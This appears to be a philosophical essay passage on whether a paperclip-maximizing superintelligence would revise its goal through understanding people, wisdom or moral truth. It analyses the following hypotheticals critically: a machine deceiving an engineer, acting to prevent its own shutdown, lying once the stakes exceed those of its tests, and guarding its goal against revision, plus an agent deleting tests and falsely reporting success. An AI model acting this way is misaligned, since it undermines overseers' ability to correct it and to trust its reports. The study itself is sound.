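The argument from goal preservation depends on the machine already knowing what its goal is. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even "maximize paperclips" leaves many questions open. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, if it snaps when used, or if there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. Since programmers can't settle all such questions in advance, Petersen argues that a superintelligence would have to learn any complex goal.

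Learning a final goal seems impossible, however. If the machine adjusts its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason appears to have been its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma". He answers that the standard can be coherence. A machine can make its vague aims and its beliefs fit together while leaving all of them open to revision, and the demand that they fit is too formal to be a goal itself. He thinks people do something similar when they work out what they really want. When Dickens's miser Scrooge comes to value cheerful company over cash, we think his new goal is better, not just different.

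Bostrom suggests that an AI could learn a goal by considering many possible utility functions and weighting each by the probability that it is the right one. Suppose the paperclip machine can make either a million clips too small to hold paper or 300,000 ordinary ones. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that tiny clips count, the million tiny ones are worth 200,000 ordinary clips on average, so it makes the ordinary ones. Learning more about why people want paperclips could lower that chance further. Understanding people would then change what the machine is trying to achieve, as well as its predictions.

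This helps the critic, but it depends on a rule for what counts as evidence about the right goal, and Petersen admits that nobody knows how to specify one. A machine whose rule refers to its designers' intentions will study those intentions and adopt what it finds. If the rule refers to the shape of objects in a set of photographs, the machine will treat the designers' intentions as irrelevant, however well it understands them.

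Petersen further argues that the machine would take account of people, starting from the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of someone who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines such a person, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will care and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent plan requires cooperating with one's future selves.

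For software that can copy itself, a future self may not be sharply distinct from a separate agent carrying on the same goal. Petersen thinks the machine would see that it stands in the same relation to its designers as its own successors stand to it, and would therefore take account of what its designers wanted, presumably useful paperclips. Because the designers' goals are connected with other people's, the machine would end up trying to reconcile everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is close to what ethical reasoning is.

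It is doubtful that an agent's reasons for wanting loyal successors also give it a reason to be loyal to its designers. A machine that wants paperclips has a reason to keep its future copies loyal, because disloyal copies would make fewer paperclips, but being loyal to its designers doesn't get it any more paperclips. Similarly, a woman who inherits a bakery may want her daughter to keep it going, but if she learns that her grandfather opened it to ruin a rival, she needn't continue the feud. Coherence also doesn't guarantee kindness, as Petersen acknowledges by citing the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering.

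Petersen estimates about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. He also makes an exception for simple goals. He says we would "still be in serious trouble" if programmers could specify a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, and if maximizing the number of such objects were enough to produce a superintelligence. His argument is most convincing for a machine whose goal isn't yet fixed, because it has no settled goal to preserve.

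### Whether rationality requires keeping a goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes means-rationality in much the same way. Southan and colleagues argue that means-rationality gives an agent no reason to keep its goal, because dropping a goal isn't a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

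In an example from the forum discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. She paints all through the first day without pressing the button, then stops. On the first day she did what her goal required, apart from pressing the button, and on the second she no longer had the goal. On the view Southan defends, she was never irrational.

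A commenter objected that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall at the time and had to keep that goal to get one. Southan answered that an agent can foresee that its present goal will fail and regard the failure as irrelevant, because it will no longer have that goal by then.

Whether that answer works depends on what the agent cares about. Suppose the agent adds up how good the world is at each future time *t*. It could use either of these sums:

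Σ V₀(*sₜ*) or Σ Vₜ(*sₜ*)

Here *sₜ* is the state of the world at time *t*, V₀ is its value under the agent's current goal, and Vₜ is its value under the goal the agent will have at that time. An agent that maximizes the first sum has a reason to protect its goal, because a later self with a different goal would do worse by V₀. As another participant pointed out, an agent that maximizes the second would want to switch immediately to a very easy goal. Southan's agent only tries to avoid failing at goals it has at the time, not to be as satisfied as possible, so it fits neither description. Neither keeping its goal nor dropping it counts as failing in that sense.

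The paperclip maximizer uses the first sum. It wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, including those made after it changes its mind, so it still prefers a million to a thousand. The timing objection does show that not every agent with a goal has to count this way. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning has another gap, since it requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

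The objection helps the critic less than it seems to. Southan claims only that AIs wouldn't be irrational to abandon their goals, not that they will, and he accepts that there may be other reasons to expect them to keep their goals. An agent with no reason to keep its goal may also have no reason to replace it with a kinder one. It might give up paperclips as casually as Marian gave up the wall, and a machine that had come to care about people might stop caring just as casually.

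### Neither independent nor locked together

Both sides have mostly assumed so far that a machine's beliefs can change while its goal stays the same. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) doubts that beliefs and goals separate so neatly. She rejects both the strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that having a particular goal makes it no harder to be intelligent, and the view that all minds converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same values.

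One of Taylor's arguments is that we can't always tell from behaviour which part of a mind is belief and which is value. Suppose agent A thinks two states of the world are equally likely, while agent B gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. B values outcomes in the first state 0.625 times as much as A does, and outcomes in the second 2.5 times as much. Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, the two agents give every action the same expected utility and always make the same choices. Taylor calls this one of her weaker arguments. It shows that we can describe the same behaviour in different ways, but it doesn't show that an agent's values will change as it learns.

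Her argument from changing concepts is stronger. An agent defines its goal in terms of the things it believes exist, and may later learn that the world isn't made of such things. Miller and colleagues mention a machine that wants to get as many souls as possible into heaven and then discovers that heaven doesn't exist. Taylor suggests that paperclips are also a category that seems most natural to minds of roughly human intelligence. A much more intelligent machine might describe the world in terms that don't distinguish paperclips from other bits of bent metal. It would have to translate its old goal into the new terms, and she knows of no satisfactory general method for doing this.

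In practice, the problem may be less serious for paperclips than for souls. People who learn that a table is mostly empty space still use it as a table. The machine could also keep its old way of recognizing paperclips and use its new knowledge of physics only to make more of them. But where the old concept doesn't settle a case, the machine has to extend it, and how it does so may depend on how it thinks.

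Taylor guesses very roughly that intelligence and values are very closely tied, though she says it is unclear exactly what she is estimating. She denies that her view implies superintelligences would be morally good. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts her point that beliefs and values are entangled, and goes further by rejecting the assumption that a "dumb target is stable under open-ended reflection".

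Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a path can end almost anywhere. If all sufficiently intelligent minds discover and obey one true morality, every path ends at the same point. There could also be a limited number of endpoints, in which case designers would have to start the machine on a path that leads to a good one. Wei Dai similarly comments on Taylor's essay that alignment seems as important as ever so long as mature superintelligences don't all end up with the same values. The critic's argument requires the paperclip machine's path to lead to human values, but showing that values change as minds grow doesn't establish this.

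### One motive or many

Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another and they have to decide which matters more. Scrooge could change because he had once enjoyed company as well as money. If he had never wanted anything but money, the ghosts could have persuaded him to be generous only by showing him that it would make him richer.

A machine with more than one motive could change in a similar way. Suppose the paperclip machine also values each forest as much as 3,000 paperclips. It first believes that changing its goal would save 100 forests and still yield 1,000 paperclips, worth 301,000 paperclips in all. This is less than the million it gets by carrying on, so it keeps making paperclips. Then it learns that changing would save 500 forests, which raises the total to 1,501,000, and this better knowledge leads it to give up paperclips.

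It does so only because the machine already valued forests enough. If it valued each forest at 1,000 paperclips, changing would be worth only 501,000 paperclips with 500 forests at stake. The break-even point for that many forests is 1,998 paperclips each. If the machine placed no value on forests, the number at stake would not affect the result.

Having many motives doesn't ensure that reflection will favour the kinder ones. One soldier may decide that pity interferes with his duty and train himself not to feel it, while another may decide that his duty isn't worth the cruelty and desert. A machine with a strong desire for paperclips and a weak concern for people might decide to give up either one, unless its motives were already combined into a single score.

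The critic may deny that people revise their goals only because of conflicting motives. The stamp collector might see that his hobby is pointless without wanting anything else in its place. We could count his boredom, or a wish for his life to make sense, as a motive. But if we count whatever moves a person as a motive he already had, we repeat the circularity in Häggström's answer to Lindenfors.

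Human experience can't settle whether an agent with a single goal would change it after questioning it, because nobody has only one motive. The closest human example Häggström offers is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose, and even an addict may be ashamed and wish he could stop. To a machine whose only goal was making paperclips, shame would matter only if it affected how many paperclips were made. To judge that goal worthless, the machine would need a standard that didn't depend on anything it already wanted.

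## Wisdom, moral knowledge and motivation

Critics who expect the paperclip maximizer to give up paperclips often say that it would be wise enough to see how little paperclips matter. Wisdom can mean knowing a great deal about life, making good decisions or caring about the right things, and people can have one of these qualities without the others. The fourth premise requires wisdom that changes what the machine wants, and the critics' argument works only if the machine acquires that wisdom by learning to understand people.

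### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes *cleverness*, which is skill in reaching any end, good or bad, from *practical wisdom*, which is good judgement about how to act and includes having good ends. He says cleverness deserves praise if the end is noble but is "mere smartness" if the end is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, which many people have without being wise.

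Suppose a swindler plans a fraud for months and gets the money. Aristotle would say that he has deliberated correctly, because his calculations got him what he wanted, but not well, because he has got himself "a great evil". The paperclip machine is clever in the same way. Its note about the storage racks was a good means of getting the steel, but writing a better note wouldn't make the machine wiser.

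Aristotle also explains why the swindler can't reason his way to better ends. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what is best, and only a good person sees this premise clearly, because wickedness deceives us about it. He concludes that "it is impossible to be practically wise without being good". He also thinks good impulses aren't enough without practical wisdom, and compares a person who has only the impulses to a strong body that moves without sight and stumbles badly.

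If Aristotle is right, no wise machine would turn people into paperclips. But his argument doesn't help the critic show that knowledge leads to goodness. If only the good can see what is best, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would struggle to see what is wrong with that goal. Aristotle thought that people become good through practice, so he would probably ask how the machine was trained before asking how much it knew.

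Aristotle also separates practical wisdom from *understanding*, the ability to judge soundly what somebody else says about practical matters. Understanding "only judges", while practical wisdom "issues commands". If the night engineer asked the machine whether she should report a colleague who drinks on duty, it might give her an excellent answer. That would show understanding in his sense, even if a similar judgement would never govern the machine's own actions.

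### What a wise person knows

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), philosophers broadly agree that a wise person has a good grasp of how to live well, but disagree about what this takes. Stephen Grimm thinks a wise person must know what is good or important for well-being, where she stands in relation to it, and how to get it.

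A machine could know that the engineer needs sleep and company, that the night shift deprives her of both, and that she would be happier working days. It could then offer her the day shift for her own sake, or because her replacement on the night shift would ask fewer questions. The philosopher Robert Nozick's list of what wise people know includes what different types of human beings are like, "as this presents dangers or opportunities", and a paperclip maximizer would study people for the same reason.

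Grimm's conditions, however, are about the wise person's own life, so whether the machine could meet them depends on what well-being is. According to desire-fulfilment theories, an agent's life goes well when the agent gets what it wants. If that is right, and if a machine can have well-being at all, the paperclip maximizer could know what is good for it, how many paperclips it has and how to get more. It couldn't meet the conditions if well-being consists of things like friendship, regardless of whether the agent wants them. Grimm also holds that a wise person succeeds in living well, and whether the machine could do that also depends on what well-being is.

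Sharon Ryan argues that wisdom requires well-justified beliefs rather than knowledge. Knowledge has to be true, and much of what educated people believed in the ancient world was false, so requiring knowledge would mean that Socrates and Confucius weren't wise. In her view, a wise person has justified beliefs about how to live and about valuable academic subjects, has very few unjustified beliefs, and is committed to living well. The person needn't succeed, because success may be out of their control. The machine could have any number of justified beliefs about the good life without being committed to living well.

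Dennis Whitcomb thinks wisdom doesn't require a commitment to living well. He imagines a man who knows how to live well but is so depressed that he wants only to stay in his room. Whitcomb would take this man's advice seriously and consider him wise. He also thinks a deeply evil person could be wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that it seems deeply irrational to know how to live well and refuse to try, and that wisdom can't be among the highest human virtues if evil people can have it. These may be good reasons not to call the evil person wise, but he would be equally dangerous whichever definition of wisdom we use.

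### Wisdom as a way of thinking

In *Wisdom*, the psychologist Igor Grossmann (2024) describes wisdom as sound judgement in complex situations, which draws on *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), including Grossmann and Melanie Mitchell, apply this idea to AI in the preprint *Imagining and building wise machines*.

Johnson and colleagues see wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that we can't solve by calculation. For example, we may be unable to list the possible outcomes, or may have to choose between values that have no common scale. Some strategies, such as the rule "avoid the worst-case scenario", deal with the problem itself. Metacognitive strategies help us manage these rules by noticing what we don't know, looking for other points of view and deciding which rule to follow when two conflict.

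One of their examples of a wise person is Ron, a political consultant who prepares for an election by imagining that his candidate has lost and asking what might have caused the defeat. This method works as well for a dishonest candidate as for an honest one. The paperclip machine could imagine that the engineer has shut it down, work out what led her to do it and remove the causes. It could also recognize the limits of its own forecasts and consult a system that could predict her behavior better. By this account, the machine would be reasoning more wisely, but it would also be harder to stop.

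Other psychological accounts include good ends in their definition of wisdom. Johnson and colleagues compare seven accounts, including Robert Sternberg's balance theory, in which wise people use what they know to achieve the common good. The Common Wisdom Model, which Grossmann helped to develop, requires moral grounding as well as sound metacognition. His earlier model of wise reasoning lists only intellectual humility, taking other people's perspectives, integrating those perspectives and being flexible about change.

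Johnson and colleagues hope that wise machines would favour the common good, because people who are good at this kind of thinking tend to be more cooperative and responsive to others. They say only that this will "perhaps" carry over to AI, and they leave open whether someone could use a wise AI for malicious ends. Their caution is justified, because caring about others may come before this kind of thinking, as it may in helpful children.

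They also suggest training AI systems to hold back from any action that might be harmful by even one of several conflicting human norms. This could well stop a paperclip machine from melting down the forklifts, but the restraint would come from the people who trained it.

### Whether wisdom has to be installed

The critic faces a dilemma on these accounts. If wisdom includes having good ends, learning to predict people doesn't obviously make a machine wise. If wisdom is only knowledge and good judgement about means, a wise machine can still pursue a narrow goal, such as making paperclips.

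The June 2026 paper *Architectural Wisdom*, by Edward Chang of Stanford, responds that designers should add the good ends themselves, because wisdom "must be installed, not deduced". In one of Chang's examples, a programmer tells a coding agent to clean up a collection of software. The agent deletes the tests that would have revealed faults, removes inconvenient files and reports success. It carries out the instruction capably but has no way of assessing whether tidiness is worth losing those tests and files.

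Chang's remedy is a layer of software that revises an objective before the system pursues it:

U′ = T(U; H, R, I)

T transforms the original objective, U, into U′ by taking account of how far into the future consequences count (H), whose interests count (R), and irreversible losses (I). If U is the number of paperclips, U′ might subtract any harm to staff and neighbours and rule out dismantling the Earth. Only people with proper authority could change these settings. If the layer worked, the machine would behave better because its designers had chosen H, R and I well, not because it understood the engineer.

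Chang supports the proposal with eight cases, including social media feeds, a surgeon's incision and a whistleblower, but reports no measurements and leaves the formulas for later work. Chang notes that language models still flatter users and invent facts even though they have become far more capable. This is some evidence that capability alone doesn't reliably remove such faults, but it doesn't show that the proposed layer would remove them, or that wisdom could never develop without it. Chang acknowledges that a system trained on human deliberation may pick up reasoning that looks wise without the layer.

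Another case is Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast before he hears the Sirens because he knows their song will overpower his judgement. Chang uses the story to argue that a wise system should protect some of its values from later revision. This precaution is wise only if the system's present values are worth protecting, and a paperclip maximizer could take it too. If it expected a good argument from moral philosophy to turn it against paperclips, it would have the usual reason to preserve its goal, and it might arrange never to hear the argument.

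### Three conditions for a moral rescue

The critic could escape the dilemma if thinking well enough about what to do eventually led any mind to good ends. This would require a standard that doesn't depend on the machine's goal, and the obvious candidate is a moral truth. Häggström sets out three conditions that would have to hold:

- **Moral realism:** There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone happens to want.
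- **Moral cognitivism:** Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what these truths are.
- **Moral internalism:** Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows these truths acts in accordance with them.

Even if it is objectively wrong to deceive the engineer for the sake of paperclips, the machine might never find this out, or it might find out and send her a false note anyway. Häggström's "Moral Realism Tall Order" combines three conditions: an objective morality exists, the machine would discover it, and the machine would act on it. He accepts that if all three hold, most of his own argument fails, and the machine can be expected to drop its goal unless making paperclips happens to be morally right.

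He doubts that all three conditions hold, but he doesn't rule it out. That possibility reduces the risk from AI without removing it. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the conditions hold should still think there is a 70 per cent chance that moral truth won't protect us in this way.

PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show what 1,785 philosophers thought about related questions in 2020:

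| Häggström's condition | Nearest survey question | Accepted or leaned toward |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truths exist | Moral realism or anti-realism? | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |
| Intelligent agents can know them | Cognitivism or non-cognitivism about moral judgement? | Cognitivism 69%, non-cognitivism 21% |
| Knowing them leads agents to act on them | Internalism or externalism about moral motivation? | Internalism 41%, externalism 39% |

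The last two survey questions concern weaker claims than Häggström's conditions. In philosophy, *cognitivism* is usually the view that moral judgements express beliefs, which can be true or false. Someone can accept this and still think nobody will ever know which moral beliefs are true. *Motivational internalism* is the view that sincerely judging an act right brings at least some motivation to do it, but Häggström's condition requires enough motivation to determine what the agent does.

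The survey therefore probably overstates how many philosophers would accept his conditions. Even on the weaker readings, at most about 41 per cent could accept all three, because only that many accept internalism. Philosophers may be wrong, but a critic who relies on all three conditions is taking sides on questions that experts haven't settled.

About 32 per cent of those who answered a more detailed question favoured *naturalist realism*, the view that moral facts are part of the natural world. They might, for example, be facts about what makes people's lives go well. If this view is right, a machine that models people closely already knows much of the moral truth. But it may know both that deceiving the engineer is wrong and that lead is poisonous to her, and be no more moved by the first fact than by the second.

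Another 27 per cent favoured *non-naturalism*, which holds that moral facts differ in kind from the facts scientists study. If they are right, the machine couldn't discover moral truths just by predicting people. It would learn what the engineer believes about right and wrong, but her beliefs might be mistaken. The critic would have to explain how the machine gets from facts about human opinion to facts about morality.

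### Reasons that any agent must accept

Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant offer another independent standard. They argue that any agent who acts for reasons is already committed to moral reasons, whatever else it wants. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard developed an influential version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that can reflect on its desires needs a reason to act on one of them.
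2. People find such reasons in how they see themselves, for example as an engineer, a friend or a mother.
3. These roles matter to us because we are beings who need reasons to act. Anyone who treats a role as a source of reasons must therefore value her own capacity to act for reasons.
4. Reasons aren't private. If my capacity to act for reasons matters, so does everyone else's.

If this argument works, the paperclip machine would contradict itself by deceiving the engineer. It relies on its own capacity to choose whenever it decides anything, so it would have to respect the same capacity in her.

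But the machine may value its capacity to choose only because it is useful for making paperclips. It can then value the engineer's capacity in the same way, when it helps her repair the presses but not when it leads her to try to switch the machine off. This treats both capacities alike, since the machine would melt down its own processors if that led to more paperclips. To show that the machine contradicts itself, the Kantian has to show that an agent can't regard its own agency merely as a tool.

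The philosopher David Enoch objects that even if being an "agent" in the Kantian sense commits us to moral reasons, someone could decline to be one. She could be happy as a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever creates this commitment. Enoch compares agency to chess. Anyone who plays chess must try to checkmate her opponent, but this doesn't give someone who would rather arrange the pieces in pretty patterns a reason to play.

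Kantians reply that we can't stop being agents the way we can stop playing chess. Even asking "Why should I be an agent?" is asking for a reason, which only agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give us a reason to care about winning it. His objection seems even stronger for machines than for people, because a machine needn't ask the question at all and could go on choosing whatever leads to the most paperclips. The engineer could be in danger from such a machine even if, as Kantians might say, it wasn't acting for reasons.

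Sharon Street has a different objection. Like Korsgaard, she thinks reasons come from the point of view of creatures who value things, but she denies that valuing something commits us to any particular values. She discusses Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who still wants to make others suffer after full reflection and with knowledge of all the relevant facts. Street accepts that, by his own standards, he has most reason to torture people. In her view, others can still condemn him and lock him up, but they can't show that he has made a mistake in reasoning.

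A Kantian can reply that Caligula's position may contain a contradiction we haven't noticed. We can call an imaginary person coherent as easily as we can write a story about a man who finds the largest prime number, so we shouldn't rely on the example alone. But we can prove that there is no largest prime number, and nobody has produced a comparable proof against Caligula. Until somebody does, the Kantian argument gives us little reason to expect that a paperclip maximizer would reason itself into respecting people.

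### Belief and desire

David Hume thought that belief can't move anyone to act without some desire, so he would have expected that a moral argument alone wouldn't move the AI to act. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

Hume's modern defenders often distinguish beliefs from desires by what we do when they don't match the world. If an engineer believes the warehouse lights are on and finds them off, she changes her belief, but if she wants them on, she goes to the switch. According to this view, a machine that learns that deception is wrong has gained a more accurate belief about the world, but it will behave differently only if it also wants to avoid doing wrong.

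A critic who accepts Häggström's three conditions has to reject Hume's view, because the conditions imply that moral knowledge must motivate an agent regardless of what it wanted before. Some philosophers do reject it, arguing that a woman who realizes she will have a toothache next week may book a dentist simply because she sees that her future pain matters. A Humean will say that she must already have wanted to avoid pain. These explanations are hard to tell apart by watching what she does, because she books the dentist either way.

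Bostrom therefore tries to defend the orthogonality thesis without relying on Hume. Besides the possibility of an overriding desire, he points out that a very intelligent agent might never form the beliefs that would motivate it. A machine's mind might also be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire. He also distinguishes intelligence from rationality. Even if some moral facts would motivate every fully rational agent that grasped them, a machine could be superb at prediction and planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

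These replies defend Bostrom's thesis, which is about what sort of agent could exist. Some are less convincing when applied to the critic's machine, which understands people very well. It could read everything people have written about ethics, so if ordinary learning can supply the motivating beliefs, it would presumably have them. The critic may also say that a machine unable to grasp moral facts doesn't really understand people. The strongest reply is then that the machine grasps these facts and is motivated by them, but is more strongly motivated to make paperclips.

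### Some motivation and enough motivation

Motivational internalism faces counterexamples among people. Some psychopathic offenders seem to make much the same moral judgements as others without caring about them, and Whitcomb describes a depressed sage who knows how to live well but has no wish to do it. Many internalists reply that moral judgement motivates people only so far as they are rational, and that severe depression interferes with rationality. But the critic would then have to show that an intelligent machine must also be rational in this demanding sense, and Bostrom denies that it must.

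Even if internalism is true without exceptions, it implies only that moral judgments bring some motivation. Suppose that judging deception wrong gives the machine an aversion to lying as strong as its desire for 5,000 paperclips. Its designers test it a thousand times in situations where a lie would gain it 200 paperclips, and it tells the truth every time. Then, in the factory, it can gain 390,000 by lying to the engineer about the steel, and it lies. Its moral motivation was genuine and had decided what it did in every test, but it was weaker than the machine's desire for 390,000 paperclips.

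The critic could object that moral reasons don't compete with other reasons in this way. John McDowell thought that for a virtuous person, moral reasons silence competing considerations instead of outweighing them. An honest person who finds a wallet may not feel tempted by the money at all. But McDowell was describing somebody who is already virtuous, and the critic can't assume that the machine is.

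### If morality doesn't favour us

Even if all three of Häggström's conditions held and moral truth completely overrode the machine's goal of making paperclips, people would be safe only if morality favoured their survival. Häggström mentions a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which it might not. If *hedonistic utilitarianism* is true, we ought to bring about as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. A superintelligent machine acting on this would turn all the matter it could into *hedonium*, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the machine would take them apart.

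Müller and Cannon also allow that morality might call for human extinction, but say that this would undermine the spirit of calling extinction a "risk". Bostrom doesn't think we would have to accept the result so calmly. He suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and nearly everything else in the accessible universe becomes hedonium. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, and people could flourish in this one for billions of years.

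The compromise would reduce the possible pleasure by only about one part in a hundred billion, but a machine that always maximized pleasure would still refuse it. People could secure the Milky Way only if they could choose the machine's values when they designed it, and they couldn't do so if the truth about morality would later override their choice. The machine would have given up paperclips, as the critic predicted, but for a goal that is almost as narrow and leaves no room for people.

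## Whether broad competence requires many values

Some critics of the paperclip maximizer argue that a machine with only one narrow value would never become competent enough to be dangerous. In their view, coping with the world takes many values at once, so a machine that valued only paperclips would be bad at both buying steel and fooling the night engineer. They make this argument without claiming that understanding people changes a machine's goals.

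### Intelligence as a package

In his book *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a superintelligent climate control system whose job is to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels. It decides to do this by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell, in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), objects that this machine is supposed to be far cleverer than any human and yet has no common sense. She describes human intelligence as a strongly integrated system, in which reasoning can't easily be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self. She expects the same of any generally intelligent machine. Its objectives would develop along with its other abilities as it took part in human society, so its makers couldn't simply insert one. Its common sense, values and social judgement would temper how it pursued them.

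Mitchell borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Our neurons do elaborate calculations, but we can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking computer might be just as unable to use its own circuits for sums. If so, we shouldn't assume that a machine with a flexible mind would keep a computer's mechanical traits, such as following a formula exactly.

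Language models partly support Hofstadter's view. They run on chips that do billions of multiplications a second, yet they can get a long multiplication wrong when they work through it in words. Developers worked around this by giving the models a calculator. The models' flexible intelligence didn't bring fast arithmetic with it, but engineers could add it, and perhaps they could add a fixed goal too.

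In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), Mitchell adds that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a superintelligence that has no goals of its own until humans insert some. But most of the evidence about general intelligence in these fields comes from humans. People inherit reasoning, fear and affection together and develop them in the same childhood, so we would find them together even if reasoning didn't need the other two. They are also partly separable, since people with many psychopathic traits are only slightly worse than others at inferring what people think and feel. Mitchell believes that general intelligence needs even our apparent shortcomings, but acknowledges that she "can't prove it".

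Even if a machine's goals had to develop through an upbringing, they would depend on what the upbringing was like. A smuggler's son may grow up with plenty of common sense and become very good at judging customs officers, and he can use these abilities to serve any goal. Mitchell lists common sense and social judgement alongside values, as if a machine that acquired the abilities would also acquire the values, but she doesn't explain why it would have to.

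### The frame problem

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel offers an explanation in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that starts from the *frame problem*. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified this difficulty for formal reasoning in 1969. When a system acts, it has to work out what changes and what stays the same. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), the philosopher Daniel Dennett broadened this into a problem about relevance, in which a system must find the few features that matter to its task among the countless features of the world.

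Dennett illustrated the problem with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build another robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, built to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, is still listing thousands of facts to ignore when its bomb explodes.

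Heylighen illustrates the scale of the problem with two calculations. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, ways to write a 500-word answer to a question. No computer could examine all the possibilities in either case, and the real world has far more.

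### Values as filters

Living things cope because evolution has equipped them to ignore nearly everything. An animal spits out a bitter berry without first working out what it would do to its stomach. Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology, called such mechanisms *vicarious selectors*, because they reject a bad move before natural selection can eliminate the animal that makes it. Heylighen's examples include pain, fear, attachment and social norms. He thinks of values as filters that pick out what deserves attention, and concludes that an intelligence without them would be overwhelmed by possibilities.

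Heylighen argues that language models learned their filters from people. A model chooses a likely next word, one at a time, given the conversation so far, rather than comparing 10²⁰⁰⁰ answers. The probabilities come from what people have written, and people mostly write things their readers will find acceptable. A model will therefore complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with "morally wrong" rather than "a type of motor sport". If someone asks it to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, its answer will cover machinery and materials. Even if it had information on how to turn living tissue into paperclips, Heylighen says, the probability that it would suggest using human flesh is zero.

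Suppose a company forces a machine to reject every consideration except the number of paperclips. In Heylighen's view, the machine loses its filters and the frame problem returns. To eliminate every obstacle to production, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and every living person. It would also have to consider how its remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but brings rust. Heylighen thinks it "astronomically unlikely" that such a machine could get into a position to exterminate humanity.

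### What the filters are for

A chess program can't examine 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences either, yet the best programs beat every human player. Suppose a program looks eight moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and there are 30 options for each move. It would have to examine about 656 billion sequences (30⁸). If it considers only the three most promising options for each move, it has to examine only 6,561 (3⁸). It picks those options by scoring positions on such things as the safety of the king and the number of pieces left.

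These scores are filters in Heylighen's sense, but the program's only final goal is to win. It will give up its queen if that leads to checkmate. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, mentions AlphaZero, which learned to play chess better than any human from little more than a description of the game. It learned which positions were promising by playing against itself, so in its case a single narrow goal was enough to produce the filter.

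Heylighen would reply that chess is a closed world. He points out that rules of thumb for one kind of problem seldom carry over to another, and he is right about the rules that programmers used to write by hand. But language models are his own example of a filter that works almost anywhere, and a machine with a narrow goal could use one. It could ask a model what might hold up the factory's steel, then rank the answers by how many paperclips it expected to lose:

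| Obstacle | Probability | Paperclips lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer stops the order | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| A strike at the steelworks | 0.05 | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| A flood | 0.01 | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Birds nest in the ventilation | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

The machine would deal with the engineer first and might never get round to the birds. Its list would be incomplete, and it couldn't prove that its plan was the best. Human managers have the same limits and still produce paperclips in large numbers. Heylighen's arithmetic shows that no machine could find the best possible plan, but a machine would be dangerous if it could plan better than the people trying to stop it.

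The theory of relevance that Heylighen relies on also fits this picture. It comes from the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and his colleagues, and *Realize What Matters* (2026) describes its central observation that what is relevant depends on what we are trying to accomplish. A buyer looking round a house notices the damp, while a burglar notices the window locks and the dog, without having to care about dogs. According to the theory, goals alone aren't enough, because people discover what is relevant by continually dealing with their surroundings. A paperclip machine could gain that sort of experience by running a factory.

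Values may not be the only possible filter. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), Murray Shanahan, who worked on the frame problem in logic, and Bernard Baars proposed an approach in which attention selects what information to ignore.

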